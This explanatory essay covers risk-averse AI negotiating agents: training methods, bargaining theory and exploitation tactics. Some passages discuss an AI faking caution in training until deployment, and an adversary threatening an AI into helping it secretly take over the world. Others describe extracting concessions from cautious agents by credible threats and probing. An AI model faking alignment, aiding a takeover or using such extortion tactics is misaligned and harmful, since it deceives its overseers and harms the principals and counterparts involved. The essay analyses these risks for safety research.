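Two more ambitious methods pay the AI real money. In Resource Lottery Training, the AI might choose between $4 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $10. The trainer reinforces choices that fit the target attitude, runs the chosen lottery and lets the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. The trainer has to know what odds the AI believes it faces, which is easiest when the odds are stated. But an AI that is cautious when the odds are stated may not be cautious in a negotiation, where nobody tells it how likely its counterpart is to walk out.

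Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning does not need known odds. In reinforcement learning, a trainer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model toward higher average scores. The new method keeps the scores but adds a payment that depends on them. For one task with a single score r, and an AI that starts with no money, the rule reduces to

payment = (1/α) × ln(1 / (1 − βr)),

where β sets the scale of the payments. The utility of the payment is then exactly β times the score, so whatever raises the average score also raises the AI's expected utility.

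If α is 0.01 and full marks earn $100, half marks earn only $38. Sure half marks and an even chance of full marks or nothing have the same average score, so training favours neither. An AI that comes to care about the money will have learned to treat a sure $38 and a coin toss for $100 as equally good, just as a CARA agent does. An AI learns nothing about risk from this method if a task can only be passed or failed, because it would maximise its chance of passing whatever its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the AI bet on its own success in such tasks.

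### Whose money is at stake?

Under this proposal, the AI is cautious with resources it controls for itself. Thornley and MacAskill argue that, with the right pay, it can still be as bold with a principal's money as a hedge fund trader is with the fund's.

A negotiator that is cautious about its own resources therefore need not be soft when bargaining for its principal. The 1 percent commission considered earlier removed most of a CARA agent's softness in a dispute over $10,000, and the payment rule above can remove the rest. The table gives a worked example, not a published result, that applies the rule to the same agent, using the principal's proceeds as the score.

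| Principal receives | 1% commission | Pay that makes the agent risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $25 | $17 |
| $5,000 | $50 | $38 |
| $7,500 | $75 | $64 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $100 |

Under the second scheme, the agent is indifferent between a sure $5,000 for its principal and an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. Against a risk-neutral counterpart that knows the scheme, the agent gets the full $5,000 for its principal and earns $38 itself.

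The principal can also use pay to give the agent a chosen degree of breakdown aversion. If the principal pays about $11 for any deal, even one that brings in nothing, and raises the fee along a similar curve to $100 for the whole sum, the agent acts as though breakdown carried a $2,000 penalty and settles for $4,000.

These schemes assume that the agent is motivated by its pay, but an agent devoted to its principal's wealth could behave differently. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that risk-aversion training also shapes what an AI ultimately values, because resources are a means to its other ends. If a negotiator cares only about its principal's profits, and every dollar adds the same amount of profit, it can be cautious about dollars only by being cautious about profits. It would then bargain softly for its principal even if its fee rewarded boldness.

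Developers may also want an AI to be cautious about the user's results. *TAP* (2026), short for tail-aware post-training, includes an example in which an AI can act at once or first check for danger. Acting at once carries a 10 percent chance of losing 1.5 units of reward, an average loss of 0.15. Checking reduces reward by 0.3, so an AI that maximises average reward skips it. On the example's risk-averse scale, the danger is as bad as a certain loss of 0.53, so the user would rather check. If the harm were a breakdown, an agent with that scale would concede up to 0.53 to avoid the risk, more than three times what a risk-neutral agent would concede. A bonus scheme aimed at the agent's own resources would not address this caution about the user's results.

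### From small gambles to enormous ones

Trainers can afford only small prizes and cannot safely offer a real chance to take over the world, so caution learned on small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

The researchers trained the model on choices with prizes of up to $100, then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomically large prizes. One option, labelled "Cooperate" in their scoring, gave a high chance of a moderate payoff, while the other gave a lower chance of a vastly larger payoff. The target was again CARA with α = 0.01.

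| Method | What it does | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate worked risk-averse answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, but includes questions where the best options are exactly tied | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to favour risk-averse answers over risk-neutral ones | 52% |
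| Activation steering | Adjusts the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

The caution persisted, at least in part, across a jump of 98 orders of magnitude. But even with the best methods, the model still chose the long shot about three times in ten, which Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues conclude is too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe. It would also be too inconsistent for a principal that wanted a negotiator to avoid a ruinous breakdown. They also trained a separate model to score reasoning, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 percent of pairs. Recognising cautious reasoning was easier than producing it, so a developer might use a similar model to check a negotiator's plans before the negotiator acts.

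An earlier abstract of the same paper reports that the caution partly carried over to computing time, lives saved and a user's money, none of which the training was about. Caution with a user's money would be a problem for a principal that had hired the agent to bargain boldly.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating the limit in words. They wrote first-person constitutions that described a risk-averse character and told the model to follow a user's attitude to risk when handling the user's money. They gave one copy of a model the constitution in its instructions, and trained a second copy to respond the same way without being shown the constitution. The training prompts were open-ended situations, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, not lists of gambles.

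With the best constitution for Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open-weight models, the share of risk-averse choices rose from 2.5 to 96.5 percent at astronomical stakes but only from 21 to 26 percent with a user's money, so the increase was largely limited to astronomical stakes. The smaller Gemma-4-12B also became much more risk-averse with a user's money. In its best version, the share rose from 23 to 57 percent with a user's money and from 4 to 87 percent at astronomical stakes. In the larger of the two Qwen models tested, the best version reached only 31 percent at astronomical stakes.

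Training succeeded with the larger Gemma model but also made it too cautious on other questions. Where the target agent would take a favourable gamble, the model wrongly chose the more cautious option 18 percent of the time before training and 38.5 percent after. All four models also became more inclined toward short-term rewards. If this carried over to bargaining, a negotiator could lose from impatience as well as from caution, since impatient parties get a smaller share when delay reduces the gains from a deal.

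The format of the decision also mattered. When the researchers asked models trained on lists of gambles to divide a budget instead, the models often put all of it into the risky option. Negotiators rarely get a list of options with stated odds, so a high score on such a list is weak evidence of how cautiously a model will bargain.

### Useful work and faked caution

Critics object that a developer that has to buy an AI's cooperation will get work only as good as it can measure. This is a serious limit in safety research, where bad work can look convincing. Thornley and MacAskill reply that developers can audit samples of the work in depth, have another AI criticise it, or delay payment until they can judge it. A five-year delay raises the $394 to about $633. A negotiator's principal can judge the work more easily because it can see the price its agent obtained, though not the price the counterpart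 would have accepted.

A risk-averse AI might also refuse any instruction that made a catastrophe more likely. Thornley and MacAskill answer that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, and could spend its pay on softening one. If it is more than 50 percent sure that it could receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe, it will follow an instruction that roughly doubles the risk. If it is more than 90 percent sure, it will follow one that increases the risk about tenfold. They admit that this is only a partial solution when the risk starts out very low, because the AI would need to be more than 99.9 percent sure to follow an instruction that multiplied the risk by 1,000.

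That gap matters for any negotiator that regards breakdown itself as a catastrophe. Accepting the offer on the table carries almost no risk of breakdown, so refusing it as instructed makes breakdown many times more likely. The reply is weakest when a principal needs its agent to hold out.

A harder problem is that an AI that already had ambitious goals, and understood that it was in training, could fake caution until its developer deployed it. Thornley and MacAskill accept that risk-aversion training may fail against such an AI. But they argue that the training makes such an AI less likely to emerge, because risk aversion is simple and a model may learn it before it can deceive its trainers. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from one pass through 32 examples. They also point out that the AI's goals can be wrong in almost any way, provided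 it is cautious about resources.

Critics respond that an AI could fake risk aversion about as easily as any other trait. The GPT-4o result shows how fast a model can learn caution, but not whether a model with a reason to resist would learn it at all. Thornley and MacAskill present risk aversion as an extra line of defence alongside trying to give AIs good goals, and at least one critic finds that narrower case more persuasive.

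### The caution that models already have

OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications for their models. Thornley and MacAskill loosely describe the current aim of such documents as constrained instruction-following, and they propose adding risk aversion about resources. They think the two fit together well because, for a model with this aim, a catastrophe would be an egregious breach of its instructions or constraints, so caution would make it more likely to obey. A negotiator built this way should hold out when its principal tells it to, as long as doing so breaks no constraint.

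Models become somewhat cautious even when nobody trains them to be. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty systematically made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 percent. The caution persisted when prompts discouraged it, so a principal may not be able to remove it just by telling its agent to be bold.

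In newer models, risk aversion is modest but grows with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the discount a model applies to a gamble's average payoff because of the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the premium was about 5 percent at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 percent for gambles worth $10 million on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from zero at $10 to about 8 percent at the highest stakes. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The larger models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, though the researchers are unsure.

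A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this caution would reduce an agent's share in bargaining. Suppose the discounts applied to gambles with equal chances of a prize or nothing, and that the agent valued its principal's gains by a power function fitted to those discounts. Against a risk-neutral counterpart, a 5 percent discount would then lower the agent's share from 50 to about 48 percent, and a 15 percent discount would lower it to about 45 percent. A principal that tested such an agent on small purchases before trusting it with a large contract would see less than half of the loss it would face on the contract.

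## When does fear of breakdown cost nothing, or even help?

The rule that caution weakens a bargainer rests on the assumptions that deals carry no risk, that each side knows the other's attitude to risk, and that diminishing returns to money fully describe that attitude. Economists have relaxed each assumption and found some cases where caution helps. In most of those cases, though, the bargainer is cautious about something other than breakdown.

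### Deals that can go wrong

Suppose A runs a joint project, pays B a fixed fee and keeps whatever is left. The project brings in $100 on average, but a coin toss adds or subtracts a sum called the swing. Without a deal both sides get nothing. B is risk-neutral, and A is either risk-neutral or a CARA agent with the α shown. The table gives A's average receipts under the Nash solution for this worked example.

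| Swing | A is risk-neutral | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $44.29 | $39.60 |
| $30 | $50.00 | $46.98 | $45.41 |
| $80 | $50.00 | $61.58 | $70.52 |

A more cautious A gets less when the project is safe or the swing is $30, but more when the swing is $80. At that swing, an A with α = 0.01 pays B a fee of only $38.42, and then either makes $141.58 or loses $18.42.

Roth and Rothblum identified this effect. A more risk-averse party will not agree unless the other side compensates it for the possible loss. In this example, caution starts to help slightly before the swing is large enough to make losses possible. At a swing of about $44, A with α = 0.01 already averages $50, although the bad outcome would still leave it with $6.

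A principal that runs hundreds of such projects and cares only about the average gains $11.58 per deal from A's caution. A principal that shares A's caution also gains. It considers an $80 swing as bad as a certain loss of $29.08, so for it the project creates only $70.92 of value for the two sides to share. A's deal is worth $32.51 of that, a little less than half. A risk-neutral agent would have done worse for this principal, because its deal averages $50 but is worth only $20.92 after subtracting the $29.08 for risk.

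Caution about the deal can also cause a breakdown. If the swing were $120, an agent with α = 0.035 would reject any deal that left B with a gain, while a risk-neutral agent would agree to an even split.

When the swing is large, A wins better terms because it dislikes the deal, which makes breakdown look better by comparison. It is therefore not behaving as a breakdown-averse agent. An agent that is risk-neutral except for a $20 disagreement penalty values every deal at its average, so it gets $40 however large the swing is.

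### More risk for the same agent

Each column of the table keeps A's attitude fixed while the deal becomes riskier. With α = 0.01, A's average rises from $44 to $47 and then to $62. Lucy White found in *Prudence in Bargaining* that a risk-averse party usually receives more once its payoff from agreement becomes risky. White compares the effect to precautionary saving, in which people with uncertain incomes save more.

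A's willingness to risk breakdown helps explain the result. An extra dollar is worth more to A on average, because it may arrive when A has little. But the deal as a whole is worth less to A, because A dislikes the gamble. A therefore gains more by holding out and loses less if talks break down, so it will accept a higher risk of breakdown. White describes such a party as behaving "more patiently".

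A CARA agent would still prefer the safe project, since the risky project's $62 average is worth only about $33 to it. But White also found that a party whose risk aversion falls as it gets richer may be better off with the risky payoff, even judged by its own preferences.

Square-root utility has this property. With a safe $100 to divide, a square-root agent gets $33.33 against a risk-neutral counterpart. Suppose the sum is instead equally likely to be $80 or $120, and the agent bears the risk. Its share then averages $37.22, which it values as highly as a certain $34.31, so it is better off than with the safe $100. A principal that cares only about the average would still prefer the $50 that a risk-neutral agent would get.

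### When the counterpart cannot see the agent's attitude

In Osborne's war of attrition, neither side knows how risk-averse the other is, and the more cautious parties concede earlier. Even so, Osborne found that a party can prefer a less cautious opponent when the two sides come from separate groups, such as employers and unions.

Suppose an employer and a union are bargaining over $100 that shrinks by $1 a day, and each demands 80 percent of whatever remains. If the union concedes at the start, it gets $20. If it waits a day, it loses 20 cents if the employer holds out but gains about $60 if the employer gives in. A risk-neutral union will therefore wait if the employer has at least a 0.33 percent chance of conceding that day. A risk-averse union with square-root utility needs that chance to be about 0.5 percent.

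In equilibrium, employers concede at exactly the rate that leaves unions indifferent between conceding and waiting, and unions do the same for employers. When some unions become more cautious, the effects follow in order:

1. The cautious unions need a better chance of an employer conceding, so employers as a group concede faster.
2. The more timid employers give in sooner, which leaves bolder employers in the contest.
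3. Bolder employers will wait even if unions concede less often, so unions concede more slowly from then on.
4. The bolder employers, who hold out longest, therefore end up with less.

Among the unions, the bolder ones gain, rather than those that became more cautious. If both sides come from a single group, the result reverses, and bold parties do better when their potential opponents become more cautious. A market in which copies of the same few AI agents bargain on both sides might be closer to that case.

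Osborne also let the parties choose between a high and a low opening demand. If cautious unions made the low demand and bold unions the high one, a bold union could profit by making the low demand too. The employer would mistake it for a cautious union and concede at the faster rate needed to keep a cautious union waiting, and the bold union could hold out to the end. In Nash's framework, by contrast, a party gains by appearing less risk-averse than it is.

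These results depend on a kind of equilibrium in which employers concede faster because no other rate would leave the cautious unions willing to wait, not because a cautious union frightens them. The game also has many equilibria, and Osborne selects the one that remains when every party expects a small chance that its opponent will concede immediately. Even if real bargainers behave this way, a bold party that merely appears cautious does better than a cautious one, and an AI agent could not keep up that appearance if its counterpart knew its design.

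### Caution about chances instead of money

The standard theory attributes risk aversion to diminishing returns to money. In the economist Menahem Yaari's dual theory, every dollar counts in full, but a cautious agent gives an uncertain prize less weight than its probability warrants. For instance, an agent that squares probabilities would treat a 50 percent chance as 25 percent. It would value a coin toss for $100 at $25, the same as an agent whose utility is the square root of the money it receives.

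Volij and Winter applied this theory to Nash's problem and found that two risk-averse parties always split a sum of money evenly, however cautious either is. A guaranteed split involves no probabilities, so an aversion to uncertain prizes does not affect it. Caution also makes no difference when the parties take turns making offers and the only downside of refusing an offer is delay.

Volij and Winter also examined the version in which each refusal carries a fixed chance of ending the talks. Refusing is then a gamble, and a more cautious party gets a smaller share, as in the standard theory. So a designer can't always make an agent very cautious without reducing its share.

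In that game, an agent that squares probabilities behaves exactly like one with square-root utility, because it treats a 90 percent chance of continuing as an 81 percent chance. Against a risk-neutral counterpart, it also gets about a third of the money.

Rausser and Simon's distinction between caution over bad outcomes and caution among good deals also explains why the classical theorem fails when its assumption is relaxed slightly. The theorem ranks one bargainer as weaker than another if the first is more averse to every gamble. When Rausser and Simon left out gambles that involve breakdown or outcomes almost as bad, the ranking no longer held, because a bargainer can be more averse to nearly every gamble and still be tougher against every opponent.

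Their illustration uses an agent that badly wants a deal but hardly cares which one. The first $5 of a $100 pie gives this agent 95 percent of its maximum utility, and the other 5 percent is spread evenly over the remaining $95. The agent is risk-neutral about gambles among deals worth $5 or more, while a square-root agent is averse to all of them. Yet against a risk-neutral counterpart, the square-root agent gets $33 and the agent that badly wants a deal gets $5.

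Rausser and Simon suggest two ways to read their result. Economists may have put too much weight on the classical theorem, or gambles that include breakdown may differ in kind from gambles among deals. The second reading matters more to a designer of negotiators. The agent that settles for $5 behaves much like one with an enormous disagreement penalty, even though it values ordinary gambles at their average payoff.

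### Experiments with people

*Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985) tested the theory on people, including the prediction that risk aversion stops being a disadvantage when a deal could turn out worse than disagreement. The results supported the theory only modestly. At the sums used, risk aversion mattered less than focal points, which are outcomes that stand out as natural places to agree, such as an even split.

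Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, studied deals that expose one side to risk. They had 48 students at Maastricht University bargain in pairs over a pie worth €20 on average. One student, the claimant, agreed to pay the other a fixed sum and kept the rest. The students learned the pie's actual size only after agreeing. Each pair had four minutes to reach a deal, could exchange only offers, and got nothing if they failed. Each student bargained ten times.

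The table lists the pies from safest to riskiest, with every listed size equally likely. The last column is calculated from their averages, counting each breakdown as zero.

| Possible pies | Average agreed payment | Talks that broke down | Claimant's average, with breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4.2% | €9.4 |
| €16, €20 or €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% | €9.7 |
| €16 or €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% | €8.9 |
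| €12, €20 or €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% | €9.8 |
| €12 or €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% | €9.1 |

As White's theory implies, claimants won better terms when they bore more risk. The fixed payment was €1.36 lower with the riskiest pie than with the safe one. But more talks also broke down, which the basic theory does not predict. With the two-outcome pies, the extra breakdowns outweighed the claimants' better terms.

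After the bargaining, Embrey and colleagues measured each student's risk aversion from choices about lotteries. On their scale, a risk-neutral person scores 0 and someone with square-root utility scores 0.5. A fixed-payment player who scored 0.5 agreed to about €1 less than one who scored 0. The Nash solution predicts a difference of €3.33 when the counterpart is risk-neutral and the pie is a safe €20. On this rough comparison, risk aversion reduced the player's payment as predicted, but by less than a third of the predicted amount. When the pie was safe, nearly all the pairs that agreed split it evenly.

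Caution cost claimants much less when the pie was risky. By the same estimates, a claimant who scored 0.5 instead of 0 gave up about 82 cents on the safe pie but only about 8 cents on the riskiest. So in the clearest case of caution costing almost nothing, the cautious side also bore the deal's risk.

In the experiment, the less risk-averse claimants gained from risk, by the equivalent of a sure €0.63 per agreement, while the more risk-averse ones had no reliable gain. This contradicts the theory that a claimant benefits from risk, judged by its own preferences, roughly when it is more risk-averse than its counterpart. When other students could choose which pie to bargain over, claimants usually preferred the safer one, though the less risk-averse claimants were more willing to choose the riskier one.

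Embrey and colleagues suggest that fixed-payment players, who could not see how cautious a claimant was, may have compensated every claimant as if they were average. A bold claimant would then have received money for a risk that hardly bothered them, much as Osborne's bold union profits by appearing cautious. The published version, *Bargaining with a residual claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2021), also points to weak bargaining by the fixed-payment players when the pie was risky. It reports evidence that the risk made the two sides' ideas of a fair deal differ more, which improved the claimants' terms but made agreement harder.

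### Safe purchases and uncertain contracts

An agent that buys office chairs at a fixed price from a reliable supplier, for example, makes deals that carry no risk the supplier would have to compensate it for, so the exceptions in Roth and Rothblum and in White do not apply. The even split under Yaari's theory also fails to hold if a refusal might end the talks. Osborne's result could matter, but only if the dispute is a waiting contest and the supplier cannot find out how the agent works. A designer should therefore expect breakdown aversion to reduce the agent's share.

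A building contract in which the builder pays for any cost overruns is different because the deal itself is a gamble. The builder's agent should ask for compensation for that risk, but it doesn't have to fear breakdown to do so. In the project with the $80 swing, a designer could have A deduct the $29.08 cost of the risk from the value of every offer and then bargain over the rest as a risk-neutral agent. A would average $64.54, about $3 more than the agent with α = 0.01. Adding a $20 disagreement penalty would then lower A's average by $10 to $54.54, the same loss as when the deal is safe.

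## How could a tougher counterpart exploit such an agent?

In most of the examples so far, both sides wanted an agreement anyway. A counterpart that knows how an agent treats breakdown can hold out for a better split, but it can also create a new danger and demand concessions for removing it, or keep returning with demands that are each too small to be worth a fight. These tactics differ in what the counterpart must know about the agent and how far it must commit itself in advance. The calculations below about lawsuits, contracts and ultimatums are worked examples, not published results.

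### A smaller share

In an ordinary dispute, a counterpart needs very little to exploit such an agent. In the $100 dispute, B needed only a rough idea of how cautious A was. B did not have to commit itself to anything, because it already preferred holding out to conceding.

Precise knowledge helps a counterpart more when the agent has a breakdown cap, because a higher opening demand then leaves the agent with less. A counterpart that doesn't know about the cap has little reason to open with an extreme demand.

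### Threats made only because the agent will pay

Suppose a firm could bring a baseless lawsuit that would cost the principal $20,000 and the firm itself $40,000. The firm has no reason to sue. It could, however, bind itself to sue unless the agent pays it $10,000. If the agent pays with probability p, the firm's average gain is

10,000p − 40,000(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 80 percent. Against an agent that pays half the time, the firm would lose $15,000 on average, so it leaves the principal alone. Against an agent that pays 95 percent of the time, it makes $7,500. The principal of the softer agent loses money in a dispute that a tougher agent would never have faced.

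To profit, the firm must know how likely the agent is to pay. It must also convince the agent that it will sue if the agent refuses to pay, but not otherwise. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer must commit himself to "a conditional choice". The agent has no reason to pay if it expects the firm to sue anyway or to return next month with another demand.

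### A series of small demands

A counterpart can also exploit the agent without promising to stop. Suppose the agent's principal holds a contract worth $10,000, and the counterpart can create a 1 percent chance of cancellation each time the agent refuses a request. Each month the counterpart asks for the most the agent will pay to avoid that chance.

| Agent | First payment | Value left after 50 demands |
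|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $100 | $6,050 |
| Square-root utility | $199 | $3,660 |
| Disagreement penalty of $10,000 | $200 | $2,100 |

An agent that refused all 50 demands would have a 60.5 percent chance of keeping the contract, so refusing is also worth $6,050 on average. The risk-neutral agent therefore loses nothing by paying. The other two pay far more than avoiding the risk is worth to their principal, and after 69 demands the agent with the penalty has nothing left to concede.

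Here the counterpart needs a fairly accurate idea of the agent's limit, because the agent will refuse a demand slightly above it. But the counterpart only has to commit to a 1 percent chance of cancellation, which is much easier to believe than a threat to start a ruinous lawsuit.

The tactic works because the agent considers each demand separately and ignores what refusing now would save it on later demands. If a single refusal would end the series, even the risk-neutral agent should refuse at once, because it would risk an average of $100 to save $3,950.

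### How a counterpart discovers the limit

The easiest way is to read what has been published about the agent's risk aversion. Forethought suggests that AI companies write risk aversion into their published specifications, and that researchers build a benchmark to measure how well models comply. It also wants developers to make their promises of payment public, so that AIs will believe them. If a specification gives the value of α, the agent's risk-aversion parameter, a counterpart can calculate how much the agent will give up to avoid any given risk.

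A counterpart can also study the underlying model. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that an agent with access to another's source code can run it and learn what it will do. The code may not be necessary. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) predicts that black-box access, the ability to query a model without seeing inside it, could make simulation a key tool. A counterpart that guesses which commercial model it faces could rent the same model and rehearse the negotiation many times, breaking off talks without losing a real deal. The rehearsals would not include the principal's private instructions, so the results would be only approximate.

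The third way is to watch how the agent bargains. In an example from Rani (2026), *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Alice's agent is buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The insurer can guess from the shrinking steps where the agent will stop.

Rani trained three kinds of program on simulated negotiations to predict an agent's hidden budget from the offers and their timing. Their estimates were within 5 percent of the budget's possible range about 82 to 83 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for a program that always guessed the middle. Rani's simulated agents moved towards their budgets along a fixed curve, which made the budgets unusually easy to infer.

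A counterpart can test for an agent's aversion to breakdown in the same way it would test for the agent's budget. It can make a demand, see whether the agent yields, and adjust the next one. If the agent has a fixed limit between zero and $10,000, and each demand halves the remaining range, seven answers narrow the limit to a range of about $80. A firm that negotiates with many copies of the same agent can spread these tests across different principals, none of whom will see the pattern.

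Current AI counterparts may not exploit what they learn about the other side. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), language-model negotiators respond to what the other side values but do not reliably use it to get something in return. A principal should not count on this weakness lasting, and a human counterpart may already be better at using such information.

### Which designs are easiest to exploit?

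Suppose the firm with the baseless lawsuit commits only to a chance of suing, for instance by leaving the decision to an unpredictable partner. The table shows the smallest chance that makes each agent pay. The CARA agent is risk-averse over the principal's money, with α = 0.0001 per dollar. The penalty is $40,000 on top of the real loss of $20,000.

| Demand | Risk-neutral | CARA | Penalty of $40,000 | Cap of 5% |
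|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10% | 3.5% | 3.3% | just over 5% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 27% | 17% | just over 5% |
| $20,000 | 100% | 100% | 33% | just over 5% |

With every design except the cap, the firm has to create a greater risk of breakdown to get more money. To extract $10,000 from the risk-neutral agent, it must accept a 50 percent chance of losing $40,000 itself if the agent refuses, an average loss of $20,000. Against the capped agent, the firm's average loss if refused is only about $2,000. Once the risk passes 5 percent, the capped agent will pay $20,000 to escape an average loss of about $1,000, so the firm can demand $20,000 as easily as $2,000. A floor on acceptable deals would stop the agent from paying more than the lawsuit would cost, but would not protect it from smaller demands.

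A counterpart can also exploit a cap on the total risk of breakdown. If the cap is 5 percent and each refusal carries a 1 percent risk, a counterpart that knows the cap can make five outrageous demands for the agent to refuse. The agent has then used up its allowance and has to accept the sixth. The chance that talks break down before then is less than 5 percent.

Concave utility takes longer to discover. If an agent refuses to pay $10,000 to avoid a 20 percent chance of the lawsuit, the firm learns one fact about the agent's curve and must still guess how the agent would respond to a different demand. But this protects the agent only if the firm doesn't know the formula for the curve. If the firm knows that the agent follows CARA, it can use the agent's exact limit for one demand to calculate α, the agent's level of risk aversion, and then use α to calculate the limit for any other demand.

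### Would a risk-averse AI give in to a threat of destruction?

The most detailed argument about threats concerns Forethought's CARA agent, which is risk-averse about its own resources. Outsiders would find this agent hard to bribe, because if it thinks its developer is slightly more likely to pay than an outsider, it will prefer a modest wage from the developer to anything the outsider could offer.

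A counterpart's threats can influence such an agent more than its principal's bonuses. Thornley acknowledges that an agent with α = 0.01 and $500 already has 99.3 percent of its maximum utility. A bonus can add at most the remaining 0.7 percent, so no bonus would persuade the agent to stand firm if the counterpart could make doing so carry more than about a 0.7 percent risk of losing the $500. Thornley's remedy is to pay the agent the $500 almost regardless of what it proposes.

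In the online discussion of Forethought's report, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how such an AI would respond to a message from a foreign adversary ordering it to help the adversary secretly take over the world. The adversary threatens to strike the data centres and leave the AI with nothing unless it makes its best effort, and promises to protect the AI if the adversary wins. Dai argued that an AI trying to minimise the risk of catastrophe would apparently give in.

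Thornley replied that the AI's developer can more believably threaten the same loss, by taking away the AI's pay. The developer watches the AI closely and can build up a record of keeping its word. The adversary sees less of what the AI does, so it might punish an AI that had obeyed or spare one that had refused. The message might even be a test sent by the developer.

He then turned this into a comparison of two ratios. Risk-averse AIs, he argues, care almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing it, so he treats the AI as trying to avoid an unmitigated one. This requires the adversary to carry out its threat and the AI's attempt at mitigation, paid for with its earnings, to fail. Writing P for probability, the AI gives in if

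P(threat carried out | gives in) × P(mitigation fails | gives in) < P(threat carried out | refuses) × P(mitigation fails | refuses).

Rearranged, the condition is

P(threat carried out | refuses) / P(threat carried out | gives in) > P(mitigation fails | gives in) / P(mitigation fails | refuses).

The left side is the adversary's ratio, or how many times more likely the adversary is to strike if the AI refuses than if it gives in. The right side is the developer's ratio, or the chance that mitigation fails after the AI gives in divided by the chance that it fails after the AI refuses. The AI gives in if the adversary's ratio is larger and refuses if the developer's is larger, so the party whose threats or payments depend more on the AI's choice gets its way.

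For example, suppose the AI expects a 20 percent chance of a strike if it refuses and a 4 percent chance if it gives in, so the adversary's ratio is 5. Suppose also that mitigation fails 10 percent of the time when the AI refuses and 90 percent of the time when it gives in and loses its pay, so the developer's ratio is 9. The chance of an unmitigated catastrophe is then 2 percent if the AI refuses and 3.6 percent if it gives in, so it refuses.

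Dai replied that some harms can't be mitigated. One of the AIs discussed in Forethought's report values blue paperclips and hates red ones. An adversary could threaten to launch a million red paperclips into space and then trigger a nuclear war, so that nobody could ever make blue ones again. Mitigation would then fail whatever the AI did, making the developer's ratio about 1. The adversary would need hardly any credibility, since a 0.2 percent chance of carrying out the threat after a refusal would be enough if the chance after obedience was 0.1 percent.

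Thornley accepted the point about the ratio but thought developers could still respond. They could promise extra pay to any AI that produces credible evidence of a threat, so that refusing gives it more money for mitigation. They could also make their own threats, such as creating a few red paperclips if they catch the AI working for an adversary. Dai had already doubted that any developer would find it acceptable to match the adversary's threat. Thornley hoped smaller or less likely threats would be less objectionable, but he was unsure whether developers would accept them.

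Thornley shows that risk aversion does not by itself make an AI surrender to whoever threatens it. He concludes that developers would usually win, but this depends on plausible assumptions about what each side can see and do, which nobody in the exchange tests on a real model. Dai shows that offering the AI extra pay fails as a defence against harms that no payment can soften, unless the AI can spend the pay on something the harm cannot undo. Otherwise, the developer would have to prevent the attack or resort to threats of its own.

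Dai's case is closer to the position of many breakdown-averse negotiators. A counterpart sees the agent's answer immediately and can carry out its threat just by leaving. If it would walk out 90 percent of the time after a refusal and 5 percent of the time after a concession, the ratio of the two is 18. A principal can still protect an agent that fears only for its own pay by paying it whether or not the talks succeed, but this doesn't protect an agent with a disagreement penalty or a breakdown cap, because that agent treats breakdown itself as the harm.

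### Keeping the attitude secret

An agent can protect itself by keeping its limit secret, but language models do not do this reliably. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents that bargain for a simulated principal with a secret limit, the worst deal the principal would accept. A rule-based agent that kept the secret obtained 70 percent of the best achievable gain above that limit. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the agent's gain fell to zero. Agents using 17 open-weight language models disclosed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model.

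The drop to zero is a worst case, because Liu programmed the counterpart to offer exactly the disclosed limit and stay there. Liu notes, citing *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), that current language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, though theory predicts that the informed side gains.

An agent that keeps quiet can still reveal itself through its offers. To counter this, Rani added random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds. This lowered the prediction programs' success rate to between 33 and 40 percent, but it also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 97.0 to 90.4 percent. Failures roughly tripled, which is a serious drawback for a principal whose main concern is avoiding breakdown.

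Even with the noise, a careful observer could infer the true budget of Rani's agents, because they never offered more than that amount. Rani suggests using a public ceiling at or above the budget instead, but with a higher ceiling, some random offers could exceed what the principal can afford. Repeated negotiations also let a counterpart combine many small clues.

A counterpart can learn about an agent's design from its silence. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes the classical argument, known as unravelling, in which people who can prove a favourable fact do so and everyone else assumes the worst about those who stay silent. Suppose five equally common kinds of agent would get 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of the pie from a counterpart that knew their design, and each silent agent gets the average for the silent group. If all are silent, that average is 30 percent, so the two toughest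 kinds gain by revealing their design. The average for the rest is then 20 percent, so the next toughest kind reveals its design too, and this continues until only the softest kind is silent.

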